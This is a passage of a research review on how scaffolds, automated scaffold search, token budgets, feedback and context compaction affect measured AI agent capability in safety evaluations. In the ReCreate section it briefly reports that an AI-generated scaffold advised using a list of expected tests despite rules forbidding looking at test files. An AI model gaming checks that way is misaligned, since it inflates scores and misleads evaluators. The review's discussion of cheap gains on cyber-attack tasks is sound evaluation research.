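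Hu and colleagues also added features to a simple scaffold one at a time. Dedicated file tools and helper agents designed for the task gave the most consistent gains in program writing, while general-purpose helpers and context compression sometimes lowered the score. Together, all the features added about seven points to the score of Qwen3.7-Max and six to that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Changing the scaffold also alters model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the consistency of rankings across scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

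Two scaffolds can also get the same score while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that disagreement would also appear if the same scaffold ran twice, so it doesn't show that each scaffold brings out different abilities. Using two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably won. Two scaffolds disagreed in both rounds of runs in 12 cases, and the same scaffold won both times in only five of them.

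Chance inflates the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds, just as it inflates the score of the best of twenty prompts. If four equally good scaffolds each run once on 63 tasks, and any two runs disagree on 13% of the tasks, the best will beat the worst by about 6.6 points on average. Chance alone could therefore explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap of 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4, but not Claude's gap of 27 points.

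## Experiments in which software designs the scaffold

A language model can design a scaffold by reading the records of failed runs, changing the scaffold's code and testing whether the score rises. Such searches often produce large gains on the tasks used to guide them, but average gains on held-out tasks range from zero to about eight points.

### Do different scaffolds solve different tasks?

One reason to have software search for scaffolds is evidence that no single hand-made scaffold brings out everything a model can do. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds for software repair, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Together, they solved 184 issues, but only 52 were solved by all five. The best scaffold alone solved 147, so GPT-4o solved 37 issues with the other scaffolds that it missed with the best one.

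That comparison lacks a control, because running one scaffold five times would also have solved some extra issues by chance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one very simple scaffold five times on 89 command-line tasks with each of three models. On average, a single run solved 68% of the tasks and the five runs together solved 82%, a rise of 14 points. Combining the five scaffolds in the ReCreate comparison raised the share of solved issues from 49% to 61%, a rise of 12 points. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but repetition alone could plausibly account for most of the 37 issues.

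No single scaffold solved all 184 issues, so a search would have to find one that combines the strengths of all five.

### The search loop

Most published systems follow roughly the same procedure, which starts with a fixed model, a scaffold *H*, a set of development tasks and a limit on the number of rounds.

1. Run the model with *H* on the development tasks. Save the score and the full record of every run, and call *H* the best version so far.
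2. Have an optimiser, usually a language model that can read and edit files, study the saved records and work out why runs failed.
3. Have the optimiser write a new version of the scaffold. It may change the prompt, the tools, the stored notes or the order of steps.
4. Run the model with the new version on the development tasks and save the results. Discard any version that crashes.
5. If the new version scores higher than the best so far, it becomes the best.
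6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the rounds run out.
7. Run the best version once on held-out tasks.

This resembles the prompt optimiser GEPA, except that the search can rewrite a whole program. Several well-known experiments leave out step 7.

Hao and colleagues give an example of the kind of problem the optimiser looks for. A model correctly fixed a bug in Django, a library for building websites, and then committed its changes, as programmers normally do. The scoring program collected only uncommitted changes, so it found an empty file and recorded a failure. Adding a rule that required the model to check its pending changes before submitting raised the pass rate by over 2% on its own. The rule clearly removed an obstacle, because the model had already fixed the bug.

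In another example, a model trained a classifier and tested it on the same data. The test showed 94% accuracy, so the model stopped trying to improve the classifier. The suggested remedy was a rule to set some data aside for testing. This rule is closer to teaching a method, although the model could already set data aside and just didn't do so reliably.

The optimiser seems to need the full records of earlier runs. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied what the optimiser had access to while it designed scaffolds for sorting texts into categories. With only the earlier code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy on the development tasks. Adding written summaries of the runs didn't help (38.7%), but access to the complete records raised the best result to 56.7%. A single test of one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, so the optimiser searches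 them as a programmer would search log files. Lee and colleagues think this approach only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

### Searches that improved held-out scores

Hao and colleagues tested ReCreate on 13 sets of tasks covering software repair, data science, mathematics and the use of everyday apps. GPT-5 mini did the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 designed the scaffolds from around 20 development tasks per domain. On the 1,681 held-out tasks, the average score was 66.2% with these scaffolds, compared with 60.1% for the best hand-made scaffold. A gain this large across that many tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

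ReCreate's gains were uneven. On one set of data-science problems, it scored 77%, compared with 64.5% for the best hand-made scaffold. On software repair, the domain that motivated the work, it solved three more tasks out of 211 in one code library and one more out of 55 in another.

Some of what the search found may also be specific to the benchmark. The notes it saved for Django include advice to run the tests listed in a file called expected_tests.txt before submitting, although the scaffold's rules forbid looking at test files. A programmer fixing a new bug would not have this list.

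Opus 4.5 is much stronger than GPT-5 mini, so as the optimiser it could have put its own knowledge into the scaffold. When GPT-5 mini was both the optimiser and the tested model, the search failed to beat hand-made scaffolds in most domains, but when Opus 4.5 filled both roles, the search beat them in all four. A strong model can apparently improve its own scaffold, while a weaker one may need help. An evaluator can therefore infer little about what the tested model could do from a failed search by a weak optimiser.

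Lee and colleagues also kept test tasks separate in two of their three experiments. In text classification, their best scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out texts, 7.7 points above the best hand-made scaffold, and it was still 2.9 points ahead on nine new datasets. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a single scaffold raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, though the search had used only one of those models.

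These gains are real, but they are poor evidence of hidden ability because both scaffolds give the model outside information. The mathematics scaffold looks up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones, and the classification scaffold chooses which labelled examples to show the model. In mathematics, ordinary keyword search over the same solved problems produced 3.4 points of the 4.7-point gain, and the better design added the other 1.3.

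### Agentic Harness Engineering

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known search for a coding scaffold. The search started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line, and GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the records and edited the scaffold. When editing, GPT-5.4 could not alter the scoring program, change the model or raise its reasoning budget. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex.

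To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues put each part of the final scaffold into the starting one by itself.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
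| Complete new scaffold | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory consists of 12 lessons from earlier runs. The new command-line tool, 1,364 lines long, shows the model hints from files near the ones it is working on. The middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools, forces one last check before the model finishes. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every run, grew to 79 lines of general advice.

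The gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, but combining those parts with the prompt gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think the parts overlap, since several make the model recheck its work, which uses up its limited turns. On the 30 hardest tasks, the model scored 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the complete scaffold.

The table is weak evidence that code and stored lessons matter more than instructions. The prompt-only version solved 60 tasks, compared with an average of 62 for the starting scaffold. All four partial versions solved a whole number of tasks at every level of difficulty, which suggests that each ran only once. If two runs of the same scaffold disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiments, the difference between a partial version and the starting scaffold has a standard error of more than three points. None of the four differences, including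 the prompt-only version's loss, would then be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The 7.3-point gain may also be inflated because Lin and colleagues chose the best of ten versions using the same 89 tasks on which they report its score. Assuming the same rate of disagreement, selection bias could account for roughly three points of the gain. More could come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks. Lee and colleagues' third experiment, which reached 76.4% on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues searched the resulting code for signs of copied answers, but that would not detect subtler fitting.

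Lin and colleagues also tested the finished scaffold on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, without further tuning. It solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more tasks than the starting scaffold (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. The survey *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives the system's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.9%, but in Lin and colleagues' paper that number is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

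The scaffold also raised other models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for a small Gemini model. Its benefits therefore aren't limited to GPT-5.4. But these same tasks guided the search for the scaffold, so the gains don't show that it would help with new tasks.

The optimiser's predictions suggest why progress was uneven. Before each round, the optimiser had to list the tasks its edits would fix and the tasks they might break. About a third of the predicted fixes happened, five times the rate for random guesses. But the optimiser predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

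### The same search with held-out tasks

Wang and colleagues repeated Lin and colleagues' procedure but split the tasks properly, using 45 to guide the search, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark. The new scaffold raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% before and after.

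They also compared the search with using the same number of runs for repeated attempts with the starting scaffold. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the model solved 72.3% of tasks when it made five attempts with the starting scaffold and picked the one it rated best. The scaffold produced by the search solved 67.4%, slightly less than one attempt with the starting scaffold. When the tests were available for feedback, five attempts with the starting scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks at least once. The search solved 79.0% at least once across its successive versions, but its chosen scaffold solved only 69.7% in a single attempt, so most of the search's apparent success came from having several tries.

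This is good evidence that a search can look productive without finding a better scaffold, but weaker evidence that such searches never work on coding tasks. With 34 test tasks and two runs each, the experiment could easily miss a true average gain of four or five points. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller search than the original, with five rounds instead of ten and one run per task instead of at least two. They switched off a component that had drawn on other public coding agents, so part of the original gain may have come from already published designs.

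Wang and colleagues suggest that searching for better scaffolds can improve little on this benchmark, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that these models can solve. The remaining failures may therefore come from the model. If so, coding benchmarks are a poor place to look for large elicitation gaps, as METR's results with Claude Code and Codex also suggested.

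### Models that build their own scaffolds for unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 should leave more room for improvement. It is a set of puzzle games on coloured grids with no instructions, so the model has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If people need *b* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores 100 × (*b*/*a*)² points, up to a cap, so it scores 25 if it takes twice as many actions as people. Later levels count for more.

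In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write complete scaffolds for these games from almost nothing. They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and each of the nine combinations built three scaffolds independently. The model wrote a first version and then revised the code twice, each time after receiving full records from five development games. No person edited anything or gave advice. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions of all 27 scaffolds on the five development games and 20 held-out games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

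Two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by 2.80 on the held-out games, from 24.5 to 27.3. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average effect or helped moderately. The 5.62-point difference between the two gains is clearer, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Anyone who looked only at the development games would have overestimated the improvement about threefold.

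Some scores changed far more than the averages. One revision for GPT-5.6 Sol changed how the scaffold handled memory and limited the number of actions, and the held-out score rose from 29 to 54 at almost the same cost. In another case, Sol's revisions replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short memory. The score fell from 44 to 22, while the cost per game fell from $31 to $7. Overall, 15 of the 27 scaffolds ended with a higher held-out score and 12 with a lower one. Many of the smaller changes may be noise, because repeated runs of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of about four points, but repeats of three scaffolds confirmed one large gain and one large loss.

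The experiment's design makes the result look worse than a normal search would. Its instructions asked for high scores at a reasonable cost, whereas an evaluator looking for the best possible score would not ask for savings. Nine of the 12 scaffolds that lost points also became cheaper to run, so some of the losses may have come from cutting costs too far.

The experiment also did not restrict the search to keeping only better versions. The models could have kept their earlier code, but none did. When Lehmann and Vahdati later selected the version that had scored best on the development games, the average held-out gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule kept the original scaffold in nine cases and cut losses from 12 to five. They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test, but most searches use one like it.

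Even with that correction, the models fell far short of what people have achieved with the same weights. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40 points on the held-out games with its own revised scaffolds. Using a scaffold developed with human guidance, it scored 100 on every public game, though researchers disagree about what such scores show. The human-guided project used all the public games to choose its final design, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, two rounds of automatic revision clearly did not close most of the gap.

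The cause of low scores also varied. Terra and Luna, two weaker models from Sol's family, did not score higher with Sol's scaffolds, which suggests that they could not play well even with a better design. Scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet 5 still scored close to zero when Sol played, so those scaffolds were bad enough to hold back a capable model.

### Adapting the scaffold during the game

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 when the model could change its scaffold while playing. They started from VISTA, a strong hand-made scaffold, and turned off its memory features. In one condition the model could only keep notes, and in another it could also write new tools and instructions for itself. Every run had a limit of 2,000 actions.

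| Model | Fixed scaffold | Model keeps notes | Model changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The models wrote tools such as one that compares two screens and lists what changed. In one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 points to 100. The same approach raised scores less on five longer strategy and simulation games, by 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

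Each of these scaffolds was built for a single game, so the gains don't show whether the scaffolds would help in other games. The gains are still stronger evidence of ability than most gains from scaffold search, because the model wrote the tools itself without being given the rules. However, a lot of human design went into the starting scaffold. Runs with the same number of actions can also use different numbers of tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra thinking between moves.

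Terra's results show how much measured ability depends on the setup. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, it averaged about four points with the first scaffolds it built for itself and less than one after two revisions. When it started from VISTA and adapted as it played, it scored 38 on a set of games that included all the games from that experiment. Because a different scaffold did much better, the failure of Sol's scaffolds to help Terra doesn't show that the model was the limit.

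### What a small budget can add

For a safety evaluation, it matters how much improvement someone with limited money and skill could get. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, on security exercises written for a high-school competition. They ruled out help from people, outside information or a stronger model, and tried five ways of improving the agent:

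- making repeated attempts at each task;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure;
- retraining the model on its own successful runs;
- having the model redesign its scaffold.

Retraining changes the weights, so it falls outside the elicitation gap as defined here. It needed only 33 successful runs to produce some improvement on new tasks.

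With one attempt per task, the agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 test tasks. A budget of eight hours on a single high-end processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompt after failures gave the largest gain, more than simply repeating attempts.

Much of this gain comes from allowing several attempts, because the 58% is the success rate for single attempts, while the higher figure includes every task solved in at least one of several. The higher figure is a fair measure of what someone could achieve if they can tell at once whether an attempt worked and can start again freely. But many real systems lock accounts or raise an alarm after a failed attempt. For those, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues counted only single attempts, and most of the cheap methods no longer applied.

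Scaffold search did less well within the budget. The model found a design that beat the original, but scores rose and fell sharply between versions because the only feedback was the overall success rate. Testing each version also used a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that full records of the runs would have helped. An actor today would also have much better models to design the scaffold.

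The size of the gain is hard to extrapolate to current models. Each of the 36 tasks is worth almost three points, and a newer model that solves most of them at the first attempt would have little left to gain. On harder tasks, it could gain more or less than the model tested here. The experiment is better evidence that improvements can take little effort. The largest one came from a few extra attempts and a prompt that the model rewrote itself, which requires no expertise in designing scaffolds.

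## Experiments on how much computation the model may use

Elaborate scaffolds usually use more tokens than plain ones, so part of their gain may come from extra computation rather than better design. Researchers have tested this by comparing scaffolds at equal budgets, and by keeping one simple scaffold and raising its budget.

### Scaffolds with equal budgets

Many experiments compare a group of model instances working together against one instance answering once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies that include such comparisons. The group beat the single answer in 123 cases where the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers independently. In 53 of those cases, the group did not beat that baseline.

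One of the nine studies had five model instances answer each question and then debate it. Average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer and 71.5% after the debate. A majority vote among the five answers from before the debate scored higher, at 74.7%, and used less computation than the debate.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single model instance and five multi-agent designs the same number of tokens for reasoning. On questions that require combining several facts, the single instance was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. They explain this using information theory. A message between instances can only contain what its sender got from the context, so passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This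 assumes that a single instance uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do when the context is long or noisy.

The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting at comparable computation on MMLU-Pro when the debate had more participants than rounds. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an open model, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting on the same benchmark. The result probably depends on the model and on how the debate works.

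The evidence for scaffolds is stronger when they give the model new information. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens per task, a loop in which the model revised its code in response to feedback solved 93%, compared with 78% for the best of several independent attempts and 73% for reasoning alone. With 1,000 tokens, the loop solved 58%, compared with 80% for independent attempts. These figures are rough because each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, but a larger budget can't explain the loop's gain at 5,000 tokens.

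### Six models with much larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the largest controlled study of compute budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave the same simple ReAct scaffold to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

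The five benchmarks were TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions in many subjects). The team used 86 to 100 tasks from each benchmark except FrontierMath, from which it used only 12. It also reused AISI's results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks. One has 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

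The budgets in the main experiment ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They rose to 50 million for the capture-the-flag exercises and 100 million for The Last Ones. These totals count everything the model reads at each step, including the session so far. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. The model therefore probably uses most of a large budget to reread the session.

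Two features of the scaffold let the models use such budgets:

- **Context compaction:** when a session passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary.
- **Repeated submission:** after submitting an answer, the model could revise it or try another approach, up to 999 times. If three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer, the scaffold ended the attempt.

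In half of the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and stopped at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition. The cyber tests, however, always used feedback.

### How to read a curve of success against tokens

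For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The curve for a set of *N* attempts is

*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts with a correct submission within *t* tokens) / *N*

The curve's height at *t* is the score the model would have got with a budget of *t*. Budgets vary so much that researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width.

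AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. The curve then passes through these values:

| Token budget | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 17.5% | 30% |

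Each budget is five times the one before and adds 12.5 points. The last doubling, from 5 to 10 million tokens, added about 5.4 points, a rate of 18 points per tenfold increase. The score is still rising this fast at 10 million tokens, so the 17.5% measured there is only a lower bound. If the danger threshold is 25%, an evaluator who stops at that budget will find the model safely below it, even though a larger budget could take the score past the threshold.

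McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget, *c*, as

(*S*(*c*) − *S*(*c*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They call the curve flat if its slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in computation, which means the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. With 500 attempts, two more successes in that doubling are enough to stop a curve from counting as flat. On FrontierMath, which has only 60 attempts per model and condition, one is enough.

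### What the larger budgets added

The table compares the largest commonly used budget for each benchmark with the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, with both feedback conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
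|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to rise little with a larger budget, but the largest budget tested was only 1.4 times the usual one. Scores rose at close to the same rate as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. On FrontierMath, the gain amounts to about one and a half of the 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

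On HLE without feedback, five of the six models' scores levelled off before 5 million tokens. The results on SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but the models may have been capable of more. Almost every attempt ended when the model kept submitting the same answer, and a scaffold that pushed it to do something else might have produced a different curve.

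In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported much larger figures for some of the same benchmarks. Performance improved by about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 to 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on HLE when it rose to 5 million. The software figure is larger mainly because the comparison starts from a smaller budget. The HLE figure is probably a relative increase, since the average gain from 64,000 tokens upwards was only about 12 points.

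### Whether newer models gain more

With the largest budgets, newer models scored higher on almost every benchmark. The rank correlation between release date and final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 on four of the six benchmarks with enough tasks to compare, but was 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, while their savings in tokens were less consistent. An evaluation with a small budget can therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

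It's less clear that newer models get more out of each extra token. Once they had begun to solve tasks, newer models improved faster on the capture-the-flag exercises, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. With six models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.60, positive or negative, about one time in seven. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

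### Cybersecurity tasks

The best evidence that usual budgets are too small comes from cybersecurity. For the March 2026 study, AISI worked with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations of AI models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than earlier models did, and could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

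About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that no model could do them. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so steady progress requires exponentially more tokens. Even so, an average attempt at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and none cost more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

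AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the result may not apply outside cybersecurity. It cites METR results suggesting that gains may not continue at high token budgets on all software tasks.

The July study expressed the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

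This is partly to be expected with longer tasks. A person given an hour to do a day's work would also fail, and the failure would be little evidence about their skill. For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the time humans needed with the fewest tokens any model had needed. Tokens rose with human time raised to a fitted power of 0.7 to 1.0. The study also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise too steeply to fit that range. Even at 1.0, where tokens grow in proportion to human time, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not 1,000 times. The round figures are therefore a poor guide to how large a budget a particular task needs.

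The token budgets that evaluations require have continued to grow. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that by August 2026, some evaluations of the most advanced models needed hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Telling the model when it is right

Feedback may inflate these scores. A model told whether each answer is correct can keep guessing after a wrong one and avoid changing a right one. Users usually can't give this feedback because they don't know the answer.

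The objection is strongest for HLE. Allowing more submissions after the first raised the HLE score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

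Even without feedback, the scoring is lenient, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

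However, some real tasks provide the same feedback. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked, a programmer can run tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each formal proof. For such tasks, scores with feedback are a reasonable estimate of what users could achieve, as long as failed attempts don't lock them out or raise an alarm. For a medical diagnosis or an expert question with no quick check, evaluators should give more weight to scores based on the model's final answer.

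### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long attempt (serial computation) or on ten independent attempts of 1 million each (parallel computation). A long attempt lets the model build on earlier work and correct mistakes. Separate attempts give it a fresh start each time. If each short attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

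1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose one long attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success. Ten short attempts do better if each has a 10% chance, because at least one will succeed 65% of the time. If each has only a 5% chance, that figure falls to 40% and the long attempt is better. When a task needs more steps than a short attempt allows, no number of short attempts will help.

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their results to compare the two ways of dividing the budget. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of tasks solved with the full budget.

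| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

Short attempts help most on HealthBench and HLE, where the model answers questions without tools. On the other benchmarks, they outperform one long attempt only when each has a large budget. The advantage tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with short ones.

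The large gains on HealthBench and HLE probably overestimate the effect of parallel computation. Long attempts on these benchmarks rarely used their full budgets because the scaffold ended them when the model repeated itself, so ten shorter attempts with the same total budget could use far more tokens. The HealthBench grader was also unreliable. In a check against two stronger graders, its scores were off by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for about a third of the submissions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true for an average but not when a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts scores high enough.

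Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied longer sessions, of up to 100 million tokens. They tested four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 tasks that have no final answer, such as packing shapes efficiently. They compared each agent's progress with what it could gain from independent attempts of equal cost. Among *n* + *m* such attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so

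P(best of *n* beats best of *m*) = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

When one set has ten times as many attempts as another, the best attempt comes from the larger set 10 times out of 11. As their token budgets grew, several agents at first improved faster than they would have from extra attempts alone. By the largest budgets, all four agents were improving more slowly than that on average, so it would have been better to use the extra tokens for fresh attempts.

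On a packing task, Kimi K2.7 reached this point after about 38 million tokens. Dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions then worked better than the alternatives. By the study's ratings, the best of the three would beat a single long session about 82% of the time and the best of ten short sessions about 89%.

On the same task, the advantage of two scaffolds depended on the budget. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, and AdaEvolve, which evolves candidate programs, both started well ahead of Kimi's ordinary coding agent. The ordinary agent caught up after about a million tokens, not counting text it had already processed. An evaluator who compared them only at a small budget would have wrongly concluded that the optimisers' advantage would last. This was one task with one model, so on other tasks or with other models the ordinary agent could catch up much later, or not at all.

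An agent that has stopped improving hasn't necessarily found the best solution. In a programming contest lasting several days, two agents stopped making much progress within their runs, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them.

### What context compaction loses

Long attempts depend on context compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, because a model can't continue once its session exceeds the amount of text it can read at once. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every attempt, so their results don't show how much it helped or how much the summaries hurt performance.

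Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much less often an agent succeeds when it has to continue from a summary of its session. They used 200 tasks that the agent had solved in three out of three runs. They interrupted a successful run, had one of 12 models summarise the session in about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best summariser of the 12.

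When the interruption came three-quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, success fell from 53% to 35% on web searches but rose from 64% to 86% on software repairs. Progress on a repair is saved in the files, while evidence from a search may exist only in the session.

These losses are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the summaries were very short and the agent could take no more steps than the original successful run had left. Some attempts would have run out of steps even with the full session.

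Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller effects in a realistic scaffold. They varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming and research tasks. But when GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced research papers, it scored 38% with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 60% at 260,000 or more. McFadyen and colleagues started compaction at 130,000 tokens, which may have held back some of the older models they tested. However, Salle and colleagues used only three papers and two runs for each setting, so even the large difference for GPT-5.3-Codex needs confirmation.

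None of the other methods tested, such as deleting old tool results or saving the full session to a file, consistently beat an ordinary summary. Removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 59% to 43% but didn't lower Opus 4.6's.

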